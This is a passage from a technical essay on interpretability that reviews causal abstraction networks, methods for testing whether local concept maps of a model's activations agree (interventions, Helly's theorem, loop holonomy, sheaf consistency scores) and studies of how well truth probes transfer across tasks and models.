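D'Acunto and Battiloro define a model's *causal knowledge* as all the probability distributions it gives for its variables, both without intervention and under every intervention. Each model is a node in a network. An edge joins two nodes if their models have a common causal abstraction, a simpler model that both can be translated into, and the edge carries that simpler model. One map projects a node's distribution onto the edge, and another embeds the edge's distribution in the node at the other end. Together, the maps express the first model's knowledge in the second model's variables.

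In one of their examples, three models A, B and C form a chain. A and B share a variable X, which summarises A₁ and A₂ in A, and B₁, B₂ and B₃ in B. B and C share a variable Y, which summarises B₃, B₄ and B₅ in B, and C₁ and C₂ in C. X leaves out A's third variable, so information about that variable doesn't reach B or C. Information about A₁ and A₂ reaches C only through B₃, the one variable of B that contributes to both X and Y. Knowledge can therefore be changed or reduced as it passes between models, and the result can differ between two routes connecting the same models.

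A *global section* of this network assigns one distribution to each node so that the two ends of every edge project to the same distribution on that edge. Neighbouring models have to agree only on the abstraction they share, so a detailed model can keep details that its neighbours lack. The paper leaves open how to learn the maps from data and what process would bring the models into agreement.

### Causal abstraction networks

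D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, address both questions for a narrower kind of network. The nodes are models of the same phenomenon at different levels of detail, such as brain models that divide the brain into more or fewer regions. An edge joins a finer model to a coarser one that abstracts it. The abstraction is linear. It sorts the finer model's variables into separate clusters, and each coarse variable is a weighted sum of the variables in its own cluster.

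The reverse direction is called *embedding*, and it uses the same weights. If the matrix V embeds the coarse variables in the fine ones, its transpose Vᵀ abstracts the fine variables into the coarse ones. D'Acunto and colleagues call a network *consistent* if embedding and then abstracting always returns the original, which means VᵀV is the identity matrix. This requirement is the *semantic embedding principle*. Abstracting and then embedding usually loses information.

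Each node can be a *mixture causal model*, in which a hidden random switch selects one of several causal graphs, and further switches can change the mechanisms of particular variables. The earlier paper used ordinary causal models and stated a theorem that an intervention on a model could produce any mixture of that model's distributions. The theorem fails for two variables with no arrow between them. If one intervention sets both to 0 and another sets both to 1, the variables always match in an equal mixture of the results. The interventions that the theorem allows can't add an arrow, so they leave the variables independent. Mixture causal models avoid this problem, and the network needs them because its models adjust by mixing their distributions.

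The later paper also changes the edges, which in a causal abstraction network carry the variables of the finer model. The finer model's distribution goes onto the edge unchanged, and the coarser model's distribution is embedded there. A global section requires the finer distribution to equal the embedded coarser one, which is a much stronger condition than agreement on a shared summary.

### A network with two nodes

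Suppose the coarse model has one variable, *y*, and the fine model has two, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Embedding sends *y* to (0.6*y*, 0.8*y*), and abstraction sends (*x*₁, *x*₂) to 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. Embedding and then abstracting gives 0.36*y* + 0.64*y* = *y*, so the network is consistent. Abstracting and then embedding takes the fine state (1, 0) to 0.6 and then to (0.36, 0.48).

The *connection Laplacian* is a matrix that records how far the nodes are from agreement. For this network it is:

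| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |
| *y* | −0.6 | −0.8 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix on both sides by a list of values (*x*₁, *x*₂, *y*) gives (*x*₁ − 0.6*y*)² + (*x*₂ − 0.8*y*)², the squared distance between the fine state and the embedded coarse one. The matrix's *kernel* is the set of lists that it sends to zero. Setting the first two rows of the product to zero gives *x*₁ = 0.6*y* and *x*₂ = 0.8*y*, which makes the third row zero as well. The kernel is therefore the line of multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 1), where *y* can take any value.

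Each point of the kernel is a set of values on which the two models agree exactly. Any distribution for *y*, together with its image in the fine model, is a global section. If *y* has variance 1, then *x*₁ has variance 0.36, *x*₂ has variance 0.64, and the two are perfectly correlated. The state (1, 0) with *y* = 0.6 is not in the kernel, even though 0.6 is the correct abstraction of (1, 0).

### When agreement exists and how the models reach it

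D'Acunto and colleagues prove that the kernel can't have more dimensions than the coarsest model has variables. It has that many exactly when a path of successively finer models leads from the coarsest model to every other model. If any model has no such path to it, the kernel has fewer dimensions and may contain only zero.

They also state that a nontrivial global section exists if and only if the kernel contains a nonzero vector. The "if" half holds, because any distribution over the kernel supplies one for each node, but the "only if" half fails for some networks with loops. One counterexample has two coarse models with one variable each, *p* and *q*, and two fine models with two variables each. Both coarse models embed in the first fine model by the weights (0.6, 0.8). In the second fine model, *p* has the weights (0.6, 0.8) and *q* has (−0.6, −0.8). Exact agreement requires *p* = *q*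 in the first and *p* = −*q* in the second, so the kernel contains only zero. But if *p* and *q* follow the same bell curve centred on zero, their distributions match everywhere, because reversing the sign of either variable leaves its distribution unchanged.

This is the same kind of reversal as the swap of "up" and "down" in the clock example. The distributions agree around the whole loop even though the translations reverse every value, so their agreement doesn't show whether a high reading means "warm" or "cold".

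#### The adjustment process

The models adjust in rounds. On each edge, the process mixes the finer model's distribution with the coarser model's embedded distribution. Each node then receives a weighted mixture of its edges' distributions, abstracted where necessary, and mixes this with its current distribution. A controller can set the weights by hand, for example to stop a model that behaves suspiciously from influencing the others.

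D'Acunto and colleagues prove that this process converges to a global section if the network is consistent and connected, a global section exists, and every model keeps some weight on its own current distribution. The proof tracks only means and covariances, and its covariance equation leaves out the spread that comes from mixing distributions with different means. In the two-node network, if all the weights are one half, each model keeps three-quarters of its distribution in each round and takes a quarter from its neighbour. If the fine model starts with all its probability on (1, 0), which abstracts to 0.6, and the coarse model starts with all its probability on *y* = 1.6, both end up giving equal probability to 0.6 and 1.6. The variance of *y* rises from 0 to 0.25, but the published equation keeps it at 0. The process still converges here, but it does so by averaging the models' distributions,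 and the resulting agreement is no evidence that either value is right.

Now suppose that the coarse model initially assigns all its probability to 0.6, so the two models already agree about *y*. The coarse model never changes. In each round, the fine model moves a quarter of the probability remaining on (1, 0) to (0.36, 0.48), and after ten rounds only 5.6% is left on (1, 0). The process has removed a detail that the coarse model cannot express, even though the two models did not disagree about it.

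The same thing happens in the paper's own demonstration, which has one model with three variables and two coarser ones with two variables each. The researchers computed both coarse distributions from the fine one, so the coarse models started as exact summaries of it. The two embeddings share only one direction in the fine model's space, approximately (0.83, 0.17, 0.56), so the kernel has one dimension. After 100 rounds, each model's distribution lay along a single line, so the fine model had lost two of its three dimensions and each coarse model had lost one of its two.

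### Learning the network from data

The convergence theorem assumes that the edges and weights are already known. The learning method is meant to recover both from the nodes' distributions alone, without causal graphs, interventions or simultaneous measurements. It still requires specifying which fine variables belong to which coarse variable.

The algorithm first rules out pairs of models whose variances are incompatible. In a consistent network, a coarse variable can't vary more than the most variable direction of the fine model or less than the least variable one, and a similar condition applies when there are several coarse variables. For each remaining pair, the algorithm searches for weights that satisfy the semantic embedding principle and make the abstracted fine distribution match the coarse one. If the distributions are mixtures, it alternates between matching their components and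 improving the weights. Composing two abstractions gives another abstraction, so the algorithm can skip any pair that earlier results already connect.

#### Synthetic tests

D'Acunto and colleagues first tested single edges, each mapping 12 fine variables to 2, 4 or 6 coarse ones, with 30 sets of true weights for each size. The learned abstractions reproduced the coarse distributions well at every size, but with only 2 coarse variables the learned weights were often further from the true ones, because many different sets of weights fit the same distributions. The researchers ignored sign when scoring the weights, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out the kind of reversal in the four-model loop.

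They then withheld the clusters and tried every way of sorting six fine variables into two coarse ones. With the right clusters, the mismatch between the distributions fell below 0.0001, and no other clustering came close. When they made the coarse distribution with a linear map that didn't respect any clustering, the mismatch never fell below 0.1. This is good evidence that the method can reject a false abstraction, at least with six variables.

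The experiments on whole networks used 10 models with 2 to 20 variables each, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 30 global sections generated for each arrangement. The method never reported an abstraction that didn't exist. The chain couldn't test this, because all 45 of its pairs are true abstractions when indirect ones are counted. The method missed some true abstractions, but fewer when it could restart the search 50 times instead of 10.

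*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026), a shorter companion paper, covers models whose distributions are single bell curves. Its algorithm, SPECTRAL, looks for weights that line up the main directions of variation in the two models, using an exact formula for each step. On the same three arrangements, SPECTRAL also returned no false abstractions, and with up to 100 restarts it found nearly all the true ones.

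#### Five trading agents

The main application is a simulated trading system with five AI agents. D'Acunto and colleagues took daily returns for American industries from 1926 to 2025, grouped into 5 broad or 10 narrow portfolios. The coarsest agent invests only in the 5 broad portfolios. Its model mixes three scenarios, each fitted to one year: a downturn (2022) with weight 0.3, a mixed market (2023) with weight 0.6 and an upturn (2020) with weight 0.1. The other agents invest in various combinations of broad and narrow portfolios.

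The learning method recovered every edge and matched all the scenarios correctly, though its weights differed slightly from the true ones. The researchers then used both sets of weights to choose investments. With the true weights, one agent split 35% of its money equally among three industries and put 65% into three others. With the learned weights, it put about 35% into one industry and about 65% into another. The researchers consider this difference largely superficial but acknowledge that the two strategies could perform differently in a real market.

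The difference looks superficial because of how the researchers built the test. They produced the four finer agents' distributions by embedding the coarsest agent's. As a result, the industries within each cluster always rise and fall together, unlike real industries, and spreading money among them brings no benefit. The 10-portfolio grouping supplied the clusters, but the finer agents' beliefs didn't come from the narrow portfolios' returns. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a network built to satisfy its assumptions, but leaves open whether independently fitted models of the market would form such a network.

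They also ran the system in reverse. They started with five investors who each divide their money equally among the available portfolios, then looked for the market outlook for the coarsest agent that would make that choice close to optimal. The best fit came at a risk-aversion setting of 0.04, with the mixed-market scenario dominant. Separate pairwise translations would not easily allow this, since here one change to the coarsest model carries through to every agent at once.

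### A person and an AI as two nodes

We can apply the framework to concept maps by treating the AI as the finer model and the person as the coarser one. An exact global section would then make the AI's distribution the image of the person's, with no detail beyond what the person's variables can express. This would be a serious problem in ARC's camera example, where the AI has separate variables for how happy people look and how happy they are, but the person has only one happiness variable. Embedding that variable would make the AI's two variables move together perfectly. The models would then agree, but only because the AI no longer represented the possibility that tampering had made the footage misleading.

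D'Acunto and colleagues define a weaker condition, *smoothness*, that suits this case better. Every global section meets it, but other collections of models can too. A collection is perfectly smooth if abstracting each finer distribution gives the coarser one. In the two-node network, certainty of (1, 0) together with certainty that *y* = 0.6 is smooth, and the fine model keeps its detail. The global sections of D'Acunto and Battiloro's 2025 network also let the fine model keep its detail. If the edge carries *y* instead of the fine variables, the models agree whenever *y* = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, which leaves two free numbers instead of one.

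Changing what the edge carries would not be enough to protect the detail during adjustment, because the same mixing rule would still abstract the fine model's distribution onto the edge and then embed it again, which turns (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48). A suitable rule would have to correct only the shared part of the fine model. Even then, adjustment changes the AI's model, whereas a concept map is supposed to describe what the AI already represents. The useful parts of the framework for concept maps are therefore the abstraction maps and the measure of smoothness, applied to models that stay fixed.

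#### Whole models instead of regions

The nodes are also the wrong kind of object for an atlas, because each is a whole model and each edge applies to all of that model's states rather than to a region. The warmth example shows the difference if temperature *a* and humidity *b* are continuous variables that can be positive or negative, and each warmth map is its own coarse model. (The cold-weather map drops humidity, which the strict definition of a causal abstraction network doesn't allow, but the algebra still works.) Embedding a cold-weather reading always gives a state with *b* = 0. Embedding a hot-weather reading, rescaled to satisfy the semantic embedding principle, always gives a state with *a* = *b*. Only *a* = *b* = 0 satisfies both, so the network has no nontrivial global section. Yet the two readings are smooth for any distribution of temperature and humidity, because each is computed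 correctly from the AI's state. Neither smoothness nor the lack of a nontrivial global section therefore shows whether the two maps agree about warmth where their regions overlap.

Mixture causal models come closer to regions, since different causal graphs can apply on different occasions. D'Acunto and colleagues cite the GPT-2 experiments of Pîslar and colleagues as a reason to think such combinations suit language models. But Pîslar and colleagues assigned each input to a model based on the input itself, while the switch in a mixture causal model is random and hidden. The abstraction also uses the same weights for every graph, so a concept can't have one translation in cold weather and another in hot. D'Acunto and colleagues mention a more flexible abstraction that would combine the components of a mixture as well as its variables, but they don't develop it.

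Size is another obstacle. The researchers say their algorithm for mixtures isn't designed for models with many variables or for large networks, and a single layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions. Their learning methods also require linear abstractions and, in most of the tests, clusters known in advance. For a language model, knowing the clusters would mean already knowing which internal variables belong to which concept. In the companion paper, the researchers add that the whole approach still largely lacks real-world applications. They also say there that they can guarantee only structural consistency under interventions, which they get from the clusters supplied in advance, and that a stronger guarantee might require data from interventions.

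## Detecting disagreement: what to compare and how many maps at once

The two warmth maps overlap on mild days, when *a* is 1 or 2. Suppose every mild day on record was dry, so *b* was always 0. The cold-weather map gives *a* and the hot-weather map gives *a* + 0, so their readings match on every recorded day, and more dry days wouldn't reveal a difference. If someone then turns on a humidifier and raises *b* to 1, the hot-weather reading goes up by one and the cold-weather reading stays the same.

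These maps agreed if agreement covers only the states people have observed, but not if it also covers the states people could bring about. ARC's camera problem has the same structure. "The people look happy on camera" and "the people are happy" match in all footage recorded without tampering, and tampering corresponds to the humidifier.

Once somebody thinks of the humidifier, the disagreement is easy to find by computing both readings for the state (1, 1). To learn which map is right, the researcher has to run an experiment that checks whether some output of the AI that depends on warmth changes.

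### What more records cannot settle

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) measures the disagreement between two causal models as the share of allowed interventions for which they give different answers. Suppose two models fit the same records but disagree on a share *D* of the interventions. A learner who sees only the records will give the same answers whichever model is true. Wherever the models disagree, the learner's answer is wrong under at least one of them. The learner's error rates under the two models therefore add up to at least *D*, so at least one of them is *D*/2 or more. This bound doesn't depend on the number of records, so collecting more of the same kind doesn't lower it.

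For the warmth maps, there are six allowed interventions, one for each state in the overlap. The maps disagree in the four humid states, so *D* is 2/3. If either map might be right, any account of mild days based only on the dry records could be wrong about at least a third of the interventions.

Khanzadeh and colleagues showed the same effect in image classifiers. Each image contained three handwritten digits, one of which was a pointer. A pointer below 5 selected the left one of the other two digits, and a pointer of 5 or more selected the right one. The correct label was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more. High digits were coloured close to red and low digits close to green, so a rule about shapes and a rule about hues gave the same label for every image.

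Ordinary convolutional networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But after an edit to a single digit, their answers differed from the shape rule's in 26% of cases, as often as the hue rule's do, because the networks had learned the hues. When the researchers gave one digit in ten a random hue, the error fell to 3% as the training set grew. A few humid mild days in the records would help the warmth maps in the same way.

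How much disagreement appears also depends on the size of the interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues measure this size, which they call "cost". For a change of colour, it is the distance the hue moves on a scale from 0 to 1. Their second set of networks had one internal unit for each digit. For those trained on perfectly matched hues, a causal model based on shapes mispredicted 6% of interventions of size at most 0.5, and 32% of those of size at most 1. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who compares only observed states, since maps that match there may also match nearby. It also suggests requiring agreement under interventions up to a stated size, as a sensible compromise.

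### Testing every input in the wrong order

Some disagreements can be revealed without intervention, by combining ordinary inputs in a way nobody has tried. In Wang's counterexample to separation, each region contains only one of the inputs *a* and *b*. The counterexample uses a machine with two states, s₁ and s₂, which outputs 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. Input *a* always sends the machine to s₁, and input *b* always sends it to s₂. After the first step, the output is therefore 0 if the previous input was *a* and 1 if it was *b*.

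Wang compares the correct explanation with a rival whose internal states connect differently. A simple rival gives the right first output, then outputs the current input instead of the previous one. These are equal as long as the input doesn't change, so no test inside either region can distinguish the two explanations.

| Inputs, starting in s₁ | Machine's outputs | Rival's outputs |
|---|---|---|
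| *a*, *a*, *a* | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| *b*, *b*, *b* | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| *a*, *b* | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The rival even passes Wang's one-step test for the whole machine, because Wang's definition allows different translations at the start and end of a step. Someone who checks explanations of a chatbot only on purely technical and purely casual conversations would likewise have no evidence about conversations that switch between the two.

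A disagreement can also remain after researchers have tried every possible input. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes two truth values and gives the right answer for all four combinations. The causal model proposed for it has two intermediate variables. With four possible bases and four possible sources, there are 16 swaps for each variable, or 32 in all. The network and the causal model give different outputs in six of the 32, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. No experiment on the inputs would reveal these disagreements, because the network's answers are all correct.

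### Sorting the views by what they compare

The approaches to joining local maps differ in which of these disagreements they would detect. The humidifier is a convenient test for all of the approaches, assuming some output of the AI depends on warmth.

| Approach | What it compares | Would it catch the humidifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | the probabilities that two agents give to the same observables | not if humid mild days have probability zero |
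| Causal abstraction networks, as learned from data | the models' probability distributions without interventions | not if humid mild days have probability zero |
| Wang's behavioural explanations | outputs from every state in the region, for every sequence of input labels | yes, if the region includes humid mild days |
| Interchange interventions | outputs after copying internal values from one input to another | yes, if any recorded day was humid, whatever its temperature |

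Interchange interventions can create states that never occurred in the records. For example, a researcher can take the humidity from a hot, humid day and paste it into a run on a mild, dry one. But if no recorded day was humid, there is no high humidity value to paste, and this method also misses the humidifier.

D'Acunto and colleagues do not rely on interventional data, which is useful where nobody can intervene, as in financial markets. This approach is less useful for a neural network, because a researcher with access to the model can change its activations at will.

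The purpose of the maps should determine how much agreement to require. A monitor that reads an AI's ordinary states needs maps that agree on the states the AI actually enters. Steering the AI through its activations, or predicting what it will do in a new environment, requires maps that agree under interventions. An AI that acts in the world can also produce cases missing from the records, such as humid mild days, so even a monitor's maps may soon be used outside the records.

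### Choosing which interventions to run

Nobody can run every intervention, so Khanzadeh and colleagues choose them with a procedure called *Interventional Separation Selection*. It starts with all the causal models that fit the records. In each round, it finds an intervention for which two remaining models predict different results, by default the one that uses the fewest resources. It runs that intervention on the real system and discards every model that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention within the resource limit separates the remaining models. If the original set included the true model, that model remains, so all the remaining models correctly predict the result of every allowed intervention, including those nobody ran.

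The experiment covered 18 networks with 10 images each. With a cost limit of 0.5, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image, while random probing took more than eight times as many to reach the same stopping point. The true model was in the original set for 96% of the images, and the final guarantee held in all 1,728 runs on those images. On the remaining images, 12% of the guarantees were false.

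Three of the networks were built to defeat the procedure. The candidate models all relied on the same internal unit and predicted the same effect from setting it, but setting it changed nothing because each network had a separate pathway for the pointer digit. The procedure runs only interventions on which candidates disagree, so it never tested this shared prediction. When the allowed interventions included setting the unit, with a cost limit of 1, 97% of runs ended in a false guarantee. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these.

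If two maps in an atlas share an error, a search for disagreements will miss it. A researcher therefore also needs to test some places where the maps agree.

### Explanations with a tolerance

So far each comparison has involved two maps. With 20 maps there are 190 pairs, and checking them is enough to tell whether all the maps agree when the explanations are exact and give one fixed output for each label. If every two regions have a joint explanation, the network's outputs for a label are equal in every two regions, and so in all of them.

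Real explanations are approximate, so Wang allows a tolerance ε. A stateless explanation counts as correct in a region if its output is within ε of the network's output for every input there. A probe's average accuracy doesn't establish this, since a single input with an error larger than ε violates the condition.

Suppose the output is a pair of numbers, and three inputs have the same label. The network's outputs for them are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, √3), the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. Each input is its own region. Because the inputs share a label, a joint explanation must use one pair of numbers for all the inputs it covers.

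Let the tolerance be 1.1. For any two of the inputs, the midpoint between their outputs is at distance 1 from both, so each pair of regions has a joint explanation. For all three, the best choice is the centre of the triangle, which is 2/√3, or about 1.155, from each corner. This exceeds the tolerance, so the three regions together have no joint explanation.

#### Helly's theorem

To see when this can happen, we can draw a disc of radius ε around each output. A joint explanation can use any point that lies in all the discs. Discs are *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a disc stays inside it. Eduard Helly's 1923 theorem states that in *d* dimensions, if every *d* + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets share a point, then some point lies in all the sets.

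On a line, *d* is 1, so checking pairs is enough. Convex sets on a line are intervals. If every two intervals overlap, the rightmost left end can't lie beyond the leftmost right end, because the intervals with those ends overlap. Any point between the two ends therefore belongs to every interval. In a plane, *d* is 2, so one has to check triples. The triangle shows that sets can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

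Wang derives the group sizes for common kinds of output. Hard classification, where the explanation must name a class exactly, needs only pairs. Soft classification gives a probability to each of *k* classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so only *k* − 1 of them are free, and the group size is *k*. Regression that outputs *d* numbers needs groups of *d* + 1.

| Output | Group size | Checks for 20 maps |
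|---|---|---|
| Hard classification, any number of classes | 2 | 190 |
| One score, or the probability of "yes" | 2 | 190 |
| Probabilities for 3 classes, or 2 scores | 3 | 1,140 |
| 3 scores | 4 | 4,845 |
| Probabilities for 5 classes | 5 | 15,504 |
| Probabilities for 10 classes | 10 | 184,756 |

Each label needs its own set of checks. Most truth probes output one score, so for them pairs are enough.

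Wang presents the larger group sizes as a prediction about when audits of local explanations will miss a global inconsistency. However, someone who has all the data doesn't need to compare groups. They can use standard algorithms to find the smallest ball that contains every output the network gives for a label, and a joint explanation exists exactly when the radius of that ball is at most ε. The group sizes matter mainly when separate teams hold the data for different regions and can compare only a few regions at a time.

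The error from checking only pairs is also small. Jung's theorem, another classical result in geometry, limits the size of the ball needed to enclose points that are all within a given distance of one another. It implies that if every pair of regions has a joint explanation with tolerance ε, then all the regions together have one with tolerance ε√(2*d*/(*d* + 1)) in *d* dimensions. The factor multiplying ε is 1.155 in a plane, which the triangle reaches, and it stays below √2, or about 1.414, in any number of dimensions. A cautious auditor could therefore check only pairs and use a tolerance of 0.7ε instead of ε. This would reject some collections that have a joint explanation with tolerance ε, but it would never accept one that doesn't.

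Wang's result covers only stateless explanations. According to Wang's slides, the joint explanation also may not be continuous, so a small change in the label could make the output jump.

### Agreeing on the overlap, or having a joint explanation

The three regions in the triangle have no inputs in common, so there is no common overlap on which their local explanations could disagree. They also lack a joint explanation on their union. Having inputs in common does not imply having a joint explanation, or vice versa.

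The two explanations of "bat" never conflict on a photograph, but they have no joint explanation even with a tolerance of 0.4, because no single number is within 0.4 of both 0.95 and 0.05. Two explanations can also disagree even though a joint explanation exists. For example, three inputs might have the same label and outputs of 0, 1 and 2, with a tolerance of 1. One region contains the first two inputs, and the other contains the last two. An explanation that gives 0.5 is correct in the first region, and one that gives 1.5 is correct in the second. They disagree about the shared input, but an explanation that gives 1 is correct in both regions.

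Which condition to test depends on whether the local maps are fixed. People who already use the maps need to know whether those particular maps conflict. If the maps are still drafts, a joint explanation is more useful, even if it matches none of them exactly.

Requiring a joint model can also reveal conflicts that experiments on the separate models can't. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) studies two causal models that share an effect, Z, one with X as the cause and the other with Y, when nobody has observed all three variables together. It shows that some pairs of models can't fit into one larger model, even though each model is compatible with its own data.

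Suppose X and Y are independent coin tosses, and Z is heads half the time whatever X is. X may have no effect on Z, or a hidden coin may decide whether Z copies X or does the opposite. Even experiments that set X by hand give the same results under both accounts. But in the data on Y and Z, Z always equals Y. In a joint model, Y then fixes Z completely and leaves nothing for X to influence, so the hidden-coin account is wrong. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) extends the problem to models that describe their shared variables in different amounts of detail, as concept maps usually do.

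### Checking loops of translations

When maps use different vocabularies, we should check whether a reading translated around a closed loop of maps comes back unchanged, which it did not for the clock. A large atlas has too many loops to test one by one, but *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) describes how to test a small number of loops whose results determine the rest.

Javidnia clustered the activations of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, treated each cluster as a chart, and linked neighbouring charts. The largest connected part had 90 charts and 173 links. A *spanning tree* is a set of links that connects all the charts without forming a loop, and for 90 charts it always has 89 links. Adding any one of the other 84 links to the tree closes exactly one loop.

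The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose one chart as the root and keep its vocabulary.
2. Work outwards along the tree, renaming each chart's readings so that they match those of the chart before it. Every translation along the tree then leaves readings unchanged.
3. Look at the translation on each of the 84 remaining links. Since nothing changes along the tree, whatever change is left on the link is the holonomy of its loop.

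The clock has three maps and three links, so it has one independent loop. We take map A as the root and rename the directions in the other maps to agree with it. A's "up" matches B's "right", so B's "right" becomes "up" and its "left" becomes "down". B's old "right" matches C's "down", so C's "down" becomes "up" and its "up" becomes "down". The remaining link, from C to A, originally matched C's "up" with A's "up". After the renaming, it matches C's "down" with A's "up", which is the same swap that appeared earlier.

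If all 84 remaining links show no change, every loop in the atlas returns readings unchanged, because any loop consists of tree links and some of these 84. But one bad link in the tree affects every loop that runs through it, so 20 loops with a large holonomy may have a single cause. The procedure also needs translations that work in both directions, as rotations do but many concept maps don't. In Javidnia's experiment, the rotation or reflection on each link records the mismatch between two ways of estimating the translation, not the translation itself.

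#### Small errors along a chain

With translations estimated from data, no loop closes perfectly. Javidnia proves a bound for rotations like the earlier one for discrete readings. The error of a whole chain is at most the sum of the errors of its links. If we replace the true translations with the estimated ones, one link at a time, each replacement changes the final result by no more than that link's own error, because rotations preserve distances.

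Suppose every link is a rotation in a plane, estimated to within 2 degrees. The total error after ten links is then at most 20 degrees, so estimation error could explain all of a 15-degree change around a ten-link loop. If a loop of three links leaves the same change, at most 6 degrees can be error, and at least 9 are real. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error after ten links would be about 6 degrees.

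Short loops therefore make better tests, and a tree that branches out from a central chart gives shorter loops than one that follows a long path through the atlas. Dropping the links with the least reliable translations also helps. Javidnia did this with increasingly strict limits. The strictest limit left 59 charts and 75 links in the largest connected part, and so only 17 independent loops. The remaining measurements were more reliable but covered much less of the atlas.

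### One score for a whole network

Holonomy concerns the translations between maps. *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (Robinson, 2018) defines a single score, the *consistency radius*, that can be used to check whether the maps' readings in a particular case fit those translations. Every region and every overlap has a value. For each region and each smaller one inside it, we translate the larger region's value to the smaller one and measure its distance from the value there. The consistency radius is the largest of these distances. If it is zero, and different values always have a nonzero distance between them, the values form a global section.

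In the state (1, 2), the cold-weather map gives 1 and the hot-weather map gives 3. If both measure the same quantity, the best value to assign to the overlap is 2, which is 1 away from each, so the consistency radius is 1.

The score also limits how close the readings can be to any consistent set. Let *c* be the consistency radius, and let *K* be the largest factor by which any translation can stretch a distance. Then every global section differs from the given values by at least *c*/(1 + *K*) somewhere. To prove this, suppose a global section is within a distance *D* of every value. Translating a region's value to a smaller region gives a result within *KD* of the global section there. The smaller region's own value is within *D* of the global section, so the mismatch between the two is at most *KD* + *D*. Robinson developed this bound for combining measurements from different sensors, in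 *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016).

A high score could come from one bad overlap or from mild disagreement everywhere. Robinson separates these cases by computing the score for each part of the network and listing which parts pass as the threshold rises. In a small example of Robinson's, the first map's readings should always be twice the second's, but the maps give 0 and 1. On the overlap, which uses the second map's scale, these are still 0 and 1, and a compromise of ½ is off by ½ from each. The best single value for the whole space is ⅓, which predicts readings of ⅔ and ⅓ and is off by ⅔ from both maps. Each region with its overlap therefore passes at a threshold just above ½, but the whole passes only above ⅔. The first threshold measures how far the maps are from agreeing on the overlap, and the second measures how far they are from having a joint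 explanation.

#### How large is too large

A score of 1 is hard to interpret unless we know how noisy the readings are. Dietz and Robinson (2026), in *Statistical Sheaf Modeling Methods for Measuring Qualia Structures*, turn the consistency radius into a statistical test by asking how often noise alone would produce a score at least that large. They divide each distance by its expected noise, which also lets one score cover maps with different units.

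If the two warmth readings have independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A gap of at least 1 would then arise by chance about 16% of the time, and a gap of at least 2 about 0.5% of the time. Dietz and Robinson's main example compares what two eyes see in the area they share. Dietz and Robinson measure each eye's mismatch against the same shared image but treat the two mismatches as independent, so their probabilities are exact only if that image has no noise.

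Using the score also assumes that the translations are consistent with one another. In Dietz and Robinson's road network, the direct route from Boston to Providence takes 1.1 hours and the route through Worcester takes 1.7. The predicted arrival time depends on the route, so the network isn't a sheaf. With the clock maps, any choice of one word for each map breaks at least one translation, so the consistency radius can't be zero, even though all the maps and translations are correct. So it is better to check the loops before the readings. We also can't tell from a score of zero what would happen under an intervention, since the warmth maps score zero on every dry mild day.

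### Tests that would settle each question

To find out whether comparing recorded states is enough, a researcher could collect pairs of maps that match on every recorded state in their overlap. They could then compute both maps' readings for edited states close to the recorded ones, run the edits on which the readings differ, and see which map predicts the AI's output. They should also run a random sample of the edits on which the maps agree, to catch errors that the maps share. By Khanzadeh and colleagues' formula, about 60 random edits give a 95% chance of catching an error that affects one edit in 20. If maps that match on the records nearly always match after the edits too, intervening adds little. The digit experiments suggest that the result will depend on how varied the records are.

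Comparing pairs of regions is provably enough for hard classifications and single scores. For probes with several outputs, the test is to compute, for each label, the smallest tolerance that works for every pair of regions and the smallest that works for all regions at once. The second can exceed the first by at most 41%, and measurements on real networks would show whether the difference gets close to that limit. For translations, the test is whether the change left after a short loop is larger than the combined error of its links.

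## Whether local descriptions of language models fit together

Nobody seems to have run these tests on human concept maps of a real language model. Studies of truth probes start from a human concept but mostly compare probes fitted to different inputs, which share no states. Studies of a network's geometry do compare neighbouring descriptions on shared states, but those descriptions are of activation clusters that nobody has matched to a concept.

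### How far a truth probe transfers

A linear probe scores each state by how far it lies along one direction in activation space. If a network had a single direction for truth, probes fitted to different tasks should all have that direction. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes carried over among three sets that test recall of facts, but biology and mathematics were isolated from the rest. Most pairs of probes had a *cosine similarity* below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

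A truth direction can fail to transfer even within one subject. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that the truth direction for medical questions stayed largely intact when the register changed, but failed when the questions came from a different collection of exam questions. Results also differ between networks. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a "knowledge direction" had an average score of 0.775 across data sets on Mistral, but only 0.546 on Qwen and 0.515 on Gemma, which is close to chance.

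The evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from simple statements. Ying and colleagues trained probes for five kinds of truth, and each probe also worked on the other four kinds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52". The probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about which country a city is in.

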